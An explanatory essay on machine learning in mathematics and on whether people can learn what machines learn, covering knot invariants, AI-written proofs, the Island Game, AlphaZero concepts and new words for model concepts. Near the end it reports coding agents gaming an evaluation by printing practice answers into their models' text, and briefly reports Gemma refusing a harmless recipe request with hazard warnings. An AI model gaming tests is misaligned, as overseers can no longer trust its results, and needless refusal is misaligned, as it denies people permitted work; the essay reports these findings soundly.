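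Three more numbers describe a tube around the knot. The tube's surface is flat in this geometry, so cutting it open gives a parallelogram. One side, the longitude, runs along the knot and has length λ. The other side, the meridian, goes once around the tube. With the longitude horizontal, the meridian runs a distance a across and b up, which mathematicians write as the complex number μ = a + bi.

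Before this work, nobody knew of a link between the signature and these geometric measurements.

### From 78% accuracy to the natural slope

The researchers used software to generate about 2.7 million knots and compute their invariants. They trained a fairly small network, with three layers of 300 units, to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. The network was right on 78% of held-out knots, compared with 25% for guessing, and was never off by more than 2. Signatures are always even, so each wrong answer was the possible value just above or below the correct one.

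To find out which measurements the network relied on, the researchers used an attribution score,

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

which is the average change in the loss L for a small change in measurement i, over all the knots in a data set X. The highest scores went to λ, a and b. Attribution scores can mislead when inputs are correlated, so the researchers trained a second network on these three numbers alone. It did about as well as the first.

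The attribution scores did not show how the three numbers combine. The mathematicians worked that out by thinking about the tube, and defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

$$\text{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu) = \frac{\lambda a}{a^2 + b^2}$$

Suppose an ant starts on a meridian and walks straight along the tube, at right angles to the meridian, until it meets the meridian again. It has travelled one longitude minus some number of meridians, and that number is the slope. If the parallelogram is a rectangle, the slope is zero.

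A linear model using only the slope also predicted the signature 78% of the time. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives three examples of how close the slope is to twice the signature.

| Knot | Slope | Twice the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 1.8 | 0 |
| 12a52 | −18.6 | −16 |
| (−2, 3, 7) pretzel knot | −18.2 | −16 |

### The first version fails

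The researchers' first conjecture was that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\text{vol}(K) + c_2$$

The conjecture was that the volume limits how much twice the signature can differ from the slope. Several large data sets supported it, but it is false.

To test it, the mathematicians had to suspect that ordinary samples of knots were missing possible counterexamples, and they had to know which kinds of knots to try. They generated about 36,000 knots by joining the ends of braids with heavily repeated crossings, and found counterexamples among them.

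They could also prove that no choice of constants would work. If three strands of a knot run in the same direction and the bundle is given q full twists, then for large q the slope is about −9q and twice the signature is about −8q. The difference between them is about q, so it grows without limit as twists are added, but the volume stays below a fixed bound.

The researchers had also conjectured from an early plot that the signature and the number a always have the same sign when the signature is large compared with the square root of the volume. They later constructed exceptions to this too, by twisting two bundles of strands in opposite directions.

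### The corrected theorem and its proof

The repair uses another measurement, the injectivity radius. Imagine inflating a ball around a point in the space near the knot until it bumps into itself, which happens because the space loops back. The injectivity radius, inj(K), is the smallest radius at which this happens anywhere outside the tube. The corrected theorem is that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

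$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^3}$$

Halving the injectivity radius makes the permitted gap eight times as large. The twisted knots satisfy this bound because their injectivity radius shrinks as the number of twists grows. For most knots the radius is not very small, so the bound remains useful. No knot in the data required a value of c above about 0.234, and the researchers conjecture that 0.3 is enough for all knots.

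The injectivity radius had one of the next-highest attribution scores, so the network was some help here too. But people had to find the proof, which has four main steps.

1. Spread points through the space around the knot, at distances proportional to inj(K), and use them to divide the space into tetrahedra. Each point needs a ball of room, and a small ball's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so there are at most a constant times vol(K)/inj(K)³ tetrahedra.
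2. Round the slope to the nearest even number, n, and draw a curve on the tube that runs once along the knot and winds around it n times.
3. Build a surface that has this curve as its edge and crosses each tetrahedron in at most one triangle or square. The number of tetrahedra then limits how complicated the surface can be.
4. Apply a theorem that Gordon and Litherland published in 1978, by which the signature equals n/2 plus a correction computed from the surface. A simple surface can have only a small correction, so twice the signature must be close to n, and therefore to the slope.

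The proof also shows where the cube comes from and why the slope and signature are correlated. The slope determines how the edge of the surface winds around the knot, and that winding supplies the main part of the signature.

Because the mathematicians understood the proof, they could improve on it. The injectivity radius is small when the space contains a very short loop, so they treated short loops separately and reused the rest of the construction with different constants. Only loops that link the knot an odd number of times cause trouble. With two strands instead of three, for example, each full twist changes both the slope and twice the signature by about −4, and no gap opens up. The refined theorem is

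$$\left|\sigma(K) - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\text{slope}(K) - \sum_{\gamma}\kappa(\gamma)\right)\right| \le c_4\,\text{vol}(K)$$

where the sum runs over the short loops γ that link the knot an odd number of times, and κ(γ) is a correction that depends on how the space twists around the loop. This recovers a bound in terms of volume alone, which is what the first conjecture had aimed for.

The theorem also has consequences for questions the network was never trained on. In Dehn surgery, a mathematician removes the tube around a knot and glues it back in a different way, specified by a fraction. The result is nearly always hyperbolic. For the pretzel knot in the table, the exceptions that Davies and colleagues list have fractions between 16 and 20, close to minus the slope (18.2) and minus twice the signature (16). The theorem explains why such exceptions cluster there, a pattern that apparently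 nobody had noticed.

### Davis's criticism of the network's role

DeepMind promoted the result heavily, writing that it had guided Marc Lackenby, one of the Oxford mathematicians, "to discover a new quantity" (DeepMind, 2021). TechTalks' *DeepMind's AI can untangle knots. But does it guide human intuition?* (2021) reported mixed reactions.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote the most detailed criticism. *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021) divides the knot project into 11 steps and finds that only two used machine learning: observing that the network could predict the signature, and identifying the three inputs that mattered. People or specialised mathematical software did the rest. Davis accepts the theorem and the researchers' account of their work, but makes three objections to the emphasis on deep learning.

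- The problem did not need it. Neural networks are most useful when there are thousands of inputs, as in an image, and no few of them decide the answer. Here there were about 12 inputs, three of which mattered, and millions of examples. Davis thinks that conventional statistics would probably have been enough.
- The network did not supply the formula. It showed only that λ, a and b predict the signature.
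- "Guiding intuition" is the wrong description. An intuitive idea makes sense to someone without calculation, and no teacher gives students intuition by reporting that a pattern holds in 78% of cases.

The researchers' own account partly supports Davis. Their early scatter plots compared the signature with several geometric measurements, and the strongest and most surprising correlation was with the measurement a. Someone could have seen this correlation in a plot without training a network, although Davies and colleagues credit machine learning with the observation.

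One reply is that nobody had found the relation, even though the field was heavily studied and the statistical tools were available. That is a good reason to try such searches more often, but not evidence that they need neural networks. A better reply is that the network gave the mathematicians a target. When the slope alone matched the 78% that a flexible model achieved with all the measurements, they had good reason to think they had found the main pattern and could stop looking for more inputs. Another flexible method might have provided the same target, so this argument supports the procedure more than the choice of a neural network.

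Geordie Williamson, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, makes a fairly modest claim for deep learning in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023). He says it helps most with the intuitive parts of the work, such as spotting patterns, guessing where counterexamples might be and choosing what to calculate next. Davis would probably accept most of this but describe it in different terms.

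Davis also agrees that deep learning did much more in the *Nature* paper's other example, which concerns permutations (ways of reordering a list). Mathematicians attach two objects to certain pairs of permutations, a graph that can have hundreds of thousands of points and a short polynomial. A conjecture about 40 years old held that the graph alone determines the polynomial. A network predicted the polynomial's coefficients from the graph, and attribution showed that the parts that mattered to the prediction contained unusually many links of one type, although the network had no information about the types. This unexpected pattern led the researchers to a way of splitting the graph into two parts, and they proved a formula that computes the polynomial from one particular split. They also conjectured that the formula works for any split of this kind, which, if true, would prove the old conjecture,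 and they checked this on about three million graphs.

### Why the method suits mathematics

The researchers could make new data whenever they had a new doubt. To test the first conjecture, they generated 36,000 knots unlike the ones they had. Goodfire's team also needed new cases to test its Alzheimer's classifier, but could not get data from more patients on demand.

Mathematical data also have no measurement error of the usual kind, such as the errors that a hospital's routine or type of blood tube can introduce into medical data. But they can be incomplete. The software failed to compute the injectivity radius for 2.8 to 7.8% of knots, depending on the data set. If those knots were unusual, a pattern found in the rest could look more general than it is.

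The first conjecture fitted large samples of random knots but failed on heavily twisted ones, much as the cow classifier failed on photographs of cows on beaches. But mathematicians can rule out such exceptions by proving a theorem for every hyperbolic knot, including those nobody has generated. A biologist with a convincing explanation for short DNA fragments must still collect evidence that it is true of real patients.

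These advantages don't extend to all of mathematics. Davies and colleagues note that the method needs many examples, a pattern that shows up in cases small enough to compute, and a function that a network can learn. If the network finds no pattern, there may still be one that it can't capture.

### The method in 2026

The physicist Jim Halverson teaches a general form of this procedure to string theory students. His *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as conjecture generation, in which researchers train a predictive model, interpret it, state a precise conjecture and prove it.

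For interpretation, Halverson advises trying simple models first, because they often do as well as deep networks on structured mathematical data. Davis makes a similar point. In one of Halverson's projects, researchers used logistic regression to form a conjecture about when a symmetry called E₆ appears in a large family of string theory models, and then proved it.

If simple models fail, researchers can use attribution, symbolic regression, or networks designed to be easy for people to interpret. One such design, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, learns a separate curve for each connection, and people can plot the curves and try to match them to known functions. A newer option is to have a language model write programs as candidate answers and another program score them. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work this way, and people can read the highest-scoring program.

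Interpreting a network sometimes reveals mathematics that is already known. Some networks were trained to recognise whether a tangled loop is really unknotted. Their confidence varied with the degree of the Jones polynomial, a well-known invariant that was not part of their training. Halverson finds such rediscoveries reassuring and treats unfamiliar patterns as leads.

Halverson writes that the network in the signature project pointed the mathematicians to the right invariants. This is more accurate than Halverson's other description, that the network had "effectively conjectured" the relation between slope and signature, because the slope did not exist until the mathematicians defined it.

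AI agents that write code and run experiments have greatly reduced the effort all of this takes. Halverson estimates that setting up such projects in string theory now takes about a tenth of the effort it did before, but warns students to check every step because a plausible derivation can be wrong.

### AI proofs and human understanding

In the knot project, machine learning found a pattern and people wrote the proof. By late 2026, AI was also writing proofs, often before anyone understood them.

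On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that one model produced them after attempting about 4,000 problems, and that each solution took an average of three hours of computing. Some came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

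One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The conjecture now has a Lean proof, but the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that apparently no human yet understood almost any of the proofs in the release. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper unclear and full of references to earlier work, with no explanation of why they mattered.

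Other proofs are far too long to read. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous statement about the zeros of functions related to the prime numbers. The Lean version has 17.4 million lines, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

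A checked proof lets people build on a result. Computer scientists can now rely on the consequences of the Unique Games Conjecture without following the argument for it, but they can't easily adapt a method they don't understand. The knot theorists could refine their first theorem because they knew which step had introduced the injectivity radius. They couldn't have learned this from a certificate that the theorem was true.

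The checked proof and the written explanation may even differ. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two do not match. Hansen thinks that the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs, in which case the computer has not checked the one people have been reading.

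Russell Impagliazzo felt this loss when AI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the limits of algorithms that he had helped propose. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he says that people who solve a problem also share the thinking behind the solution, "which is often more valuable than the solution itself". He expects AI to do most of the solving and people to verify and explain, though perhaps only until AI improves further.

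STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires every submission for its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are also public and carry their authors' names, whereas the 2026 meeting required anonymous papers, according to STOC's *General Information*. The video requirement shows that the committee wants evidence of understanding as well as a correct proof. But an author can rehearse a talk, so a good video is only moderate evidence that the author could extend the work.

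People can sometimes recover an explanation after the proof exists. Moshkovitz studied the Unique Games proof with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. About a month after the release, she was explaining the proof at a whiteboard. Aaronson announced a two-hour version of the talk in *Podcast about the Topic*, with the first hour on the ideas listeners would need and the second on the new construction.

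## Chess and noughts and crosses: whether people can learn what a machine learned

What listeners can do after a talk about a proof is better evidence that they understand it than their feeling that they do. In 1988 Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed judging learning programs by a test of this kind. Ai, Langer and colleagues describe Michie's three levels in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025).

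- Weak: the program uses data to improve its own performance.
- Strong: the program also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules.
- Ultra-strong: people who study what the program has learned then do better on new cases than people who learn from the examples alone.

A neural network normally reaches only the weak level. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) mentions early programs that reached the strong level by learning chess endgames as decision trees, but the trees were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits Stephen Muggleton and colleagues with the first experiment to demonstrate ultra-strong learning, in which people classified new examples better after reading rules that a program had learned.

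### A game on three islands

In 2020 Ai and colleagues tested whether a program's rules could help people play a simple game. They measured the effect of an explanation as

$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C$$

where C_ex is the average accuracy on new questions of people who studied the explanation, and C is the accuracy of similar people who studied only examples. If the two groups score 70% and 55%, the effect is +15 points. A negative value means that the explanation did harm.

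The researchers first used noughts and crosses to test London undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers, and found no consistent effect. They think the adults already played too well to improve much, and that the pupils were overwhelmed by the amount of information.

They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, which has nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning sets correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people notice this.

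The program learned its rules by playing against a perfect opponent. The researchers had given it the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its rules for the first player amount to this:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make two pairs and leave the opponent with none. The opponent cannot win at once and can block only one pair.
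- To win in three moves, make one pair, so that the opponent has to block it, and choose it so that the rule for winning in two moves then applies.

Ninety online workers answered 15 questions before training and 15 afterwards, five for each length of win. During training, everyone found out which moves were right, and one group also saw the program's rules in words and pictures. The researchers analysed the 58 people whose scores before training were close to the average, 29 in each group.

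| Length of win | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|
| One move | No significant difference |
| Two moves | People with the explanation did better (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | People with the explanation got worse, from the same starting level (p = 0.005) |

The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Because there were three comparisons, a cautious reader would want a p-value below about 0.017, and only the harmful effect meets that standard. A second trial with university students was too small to be conclusive, since the analysis covered nine people, only two of whom had learned without explanations.

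### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window". The rule must be short enough to learn, and applying it must take less effort than working out the answer from the basic rules of the game. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because anyone who knows the game would complete the line anyway. The rule for winning in three moves is too long. It has seven clauses when written out in full, and people who learned only some of them made mistakes.

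The researchers measure a rule's length by how many rules of the same size a learner would have to search through. In this game, there are 32ⁿ possible rules with n clauses, which is about a thousand for two clauses, a million for four and 34 billion for seven. Participants' written answers suggested that online workers could take in about two clauses and students about four.

These limits come from the experiment they are meant to explain, so they still need testing on new people. The harm might also come partly from the wording. A teacher who explained the rule for three moves in stages might get a better result than the researchers' text.

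The researchers also asked participants to describe their strategies. Those who described a strategy well had usually chosen the right move. But, as with driving, people could also do something they couldn't put into words. Nobody gave a good description of how to win in three moves, even though participants had chosen correctly in about half or more of the cases they were asked to describe.

### Teaching the parts in order

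*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people learn a long procedure better if they learn one of its parts first. The procedure was merge sort, which sorts a list by merging short sorted lists into longer ones. Participants arranged fruit by weight, using only a balance that compared two pieces at a time. Some learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort, and others learned to sort first. About half of each group also saw explanations of merging based on rules that a program had learned.

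The analysis covered 79 people in four groups of 19 or 20. Those who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task.

The researchers attribute the benefit of learning merging first to a smaller search. Someone who already knows how to merge needs a sorting rule of three clauses, built from eight known operations, so there are roughly 8³ = 512 possibilities. Without that knowledge, they need five clauses built from six operations, which gives roughly 6⁵ = 7,776. However, people who learned merging first also practised sorting closer to the final sorting test, which the researchers accept may have helped them.

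Explanations may have changed how people sorted, although they didn't raise the scores. The researchers compared each person's sequence of weighings with 24 sorting algorithms. Among people who learned merging first with explanations, the number who used something like quicksort, an efficient method that repeatedly splits a list in two, rose from 7 of 20 in training to 13 in the test. Without explanations, the number who used something like merge sort rose from 2 to 9. The researchers say that novices rediscovered these methods, but that is generous, since more than a quarter of the two groups' test answers matched none of the algorithms.

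### Explanations that AI judges preferred

In those experiments, experts wrote templates to turn the program's rules into English. In a 2025 study, Ai and colleagues used language models to do this, and taught people a general strategy for finding faults, which is to choose the test that splits the possible causes most evenly. If a circuit has eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four always leaves four. A test that splits them one and seven leaves seven most of the time, and 6.25 on average.

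Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, rated the new explanations above the templates from the earlier experiments. The researchers checked the best-rated ones for errors and then tested them on people. Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 40 had only examples, 62 also had the language models' explanations, and 42 had short explanations by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related problems, one about blocked water pipes and one about searching an ordered list.

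Among the 56 people who had started best, those with the experts' explanations did better on circuits than either other group. The language models' explanations still gave no advantage over examples alone. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. They suspect that the language models' explanations were too long for the task, a fault that the AI judges did not penalise. The models date from early 2025. Newer ones may write better explanations, but a high rating from another model would not show that they do.

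### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

A short rule is enough to play noughts and crosses well, but nobody has one for chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that its network encodes many human chess concepts, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

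AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers used both.

1. They picked positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength preferred different moves. Such positions probably depend on ideas that the program learned late in training.
2. For each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and several worse ones from its search, and recorded the network's activity after each move.
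3. They looked for a direction v in that activity that separates the preferred continuation from the worse ones:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here z_t⁺ is the activity at step t of the preferred continuation, and z_t⁻ is the activity at the same step of a worse one. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small makes most of them zero.

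4. They searched for other positions in which the same v separates good continuations from bad ones. These became puzzles for teaching the concept.

The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction, so it would miss concepts that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

The researchers then filtered the candidates, first by testing whether another network could learn each concept. This student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the puzzles for that concept. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the remaining concepts, students trained on the concept's own puzzles improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

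The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran human and AlphaZero games through the network and extracted the main directions of activity for each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always reconstructed it better than the same number of human ones. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

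This is a reasonable test of whether a concept shows up in human games, but not of whether people know it. Grandmasters may understand a plan that they rarely play because it is too risky against a human opponent. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent evidence that strong chess networks depart from human concepts. It studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in its deeper layers the accuracy was only 50 to 65%.

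### What four grandmasters learned

All four grandmasters hold or have held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
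|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the players improved from 13 of 52 puzzles correct (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Schut and colleagues report the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would be correct for a score of 7 of 16. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

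The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles must have a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, but much less clearly than the researchers suggest.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The players might have improved just as much by studying random AlphaZero positions, or by getting used to the puzzles. The researchers made this kind of comparison for the student networks but not for the players. Even with only four people, they could have tested each player on concepts that the player had not studied. They mention that the training may have prompted players to look for strange moves in general, though they think such experienced players do this anyway. They describe the result as a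 proof of concept and call for a larger study.

A solution also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) separate three things such tests can measure: whether people can predict a model's output, whether they know the right answer, and whether they can recognise the model's mistakes. They argue that an explanation of a model can help people predict its output, but can help with the other two only if people bring their own knowledge of the task. The people who learned from morphed mug shots had learned to predict a network's output, and the grandmasters may have done the same with AlphaZero. The distinction matters less in chess, because AlphaZero's move is usually better than a person's.

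### A rule people can state and a skill they can show

One of the chess puzzles shows how hard the concepts are to describe. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to attack along a diagonal, and brought it back to the grandmaster's square after Black had pushed a pawn to drive it away. This took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

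The researchers suggest that the concept is about using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the position of one's own pieces. But they admit that it isn't clear exactly what its puzzles have in common, and their method does not produce a written description. The player who studied this concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles beforehand and 2 of 4 afterwards.

The rule for winning the Island Game in two moves is much easier to test, because anyone can look for a position in which it fails. It works because the opponent can block only one pair, so people can work out that it should also hold in other games in which players complete lines. They can also build on it, since the rule for winning in three moves uses it.

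If a player who has studied the chess concept misses a move, nobody can tell whether the concept is wrong, the player learned it badly or it doesn't apply to the position. Other researchers can use the published puzzles, but they can't look for the concept in new positions because AlphaZero's code is not public. So the chess concept is not yet an explanatory theory, even a small one like the Island Game rule.

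A grandmaster said AlphaZero's queen move in another puzzle stops a black knight, protects a pawn and prepares an advance on the other side of the board. Players could turn such remarks into a general rule and check it on more puzzles that illustrate the same concept. But people may not be able to use a rule even when it is put into words, as happened with the explanation for winning in three moves.

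### New words for machine concepts

Existing words may be a poor fit for what a machine has learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new ones. They cite the AlphaZero study, which Kim also worked on, as evidence that people can learn unfamiliar machine concepts.

They mainly argue that people and machines form different concepts, so understanding AI is a problem of communication, and both sides need words for concepts that only one of them has. They expect new words to make researchers less likely to see familiar human ideas in a machine. In 2017 OpenAI found a single neuron that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. The name suggests that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment. With a new word, researchers would be more likely to check where the two differ.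 A good new word would also be general enough to reuse, specific enough to be informative, and possible to combine with other words.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any concept with the words they already have, but argue that descriptions of new concepts would be too long to use in conversation. Chess players, for example, talk about forks and pins without defining them each time. Hewitt and colleagues also accept that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it. A name for AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre would help players discuss it, but they wouldn't learn from the name when the manoeuvre works.

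In a small experiment, the researchers made a new word for what the language model Gemma treats as a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them. The researchers then trained only the list of numbers that represents the new word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, so that asking for an answer of this kind made high-scoring answers more likely. Asking for extremely good answers in this sense gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5, and asking for the opposite gave 3.2. When asked for the opposite kind of tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma often gave its lowest scores to refusals.

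In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues went on to ask Gemma what such new words mean. They checked each description by putting it in place of the new word and measuring whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. Averaged over seven concepts, the new words produced 92% of the intended change, Gemma's longer descriptions 83%, and its best one-word synonyms 39%.

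Some of the synonyms make sense only to machines. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median reply of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 to 4. Few people would guess that a "lack answer" is a short one, so a description can pass a test on machines and still convey very little to people.

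### Explanations for machine readers

Some researchers now want explanations that machines can use. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* that AI agents increasingly analyse data with tools made for human readers, such as charts. They had coding agents invent statistical models that are accurate and easy for a language model to read.

They measured readability by giving a language model only the printed text of a fitted model and asking it questions, such as what the fitted model predicts for a given input or which input matters most. One of the new models, HingeEBM, scored 71% on questions that the coding agents had not seen. Its predictions were almost as accurate as those of TabPFN, an opaque network that scored 17% on the questions. A package of ten such models improved the work of four AI data analysts by 8 to 73%, with the largest gains for the weakest analysts.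 Another language model marked that work against analyses by human experts.

Some of the coding agents cheated by printing the answers to the practice questions in the model's text, which the researchers discovered because those models did much worse on new questions. Another problem is that HingeEBM prints a simplified equation but predicts with a more precise function. Rudin's objection to explanations of black boxes applies here too, because the equation the agent reads must sometimes disagree with the model.

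Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures readability for people. In the study of fault-finding, explanations that AI judges preferred did not help people learn, which is a reason for caution.

Who needs to understand a model depends on how it will be used. An agent that chooses the next experiment may need only text it can read correctly, just as a computer can check an AI-written proof that no person has followed. A doctor deciding whether to overrule a model needs an explanation that doctors can understand. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central aim for AI systems that do science, and that these systems should adapt their explanations to what each scientist already knows. The Island Game gives some support for adapting explanations, since students could describe about twice as much of the longest rule as online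 workers could.
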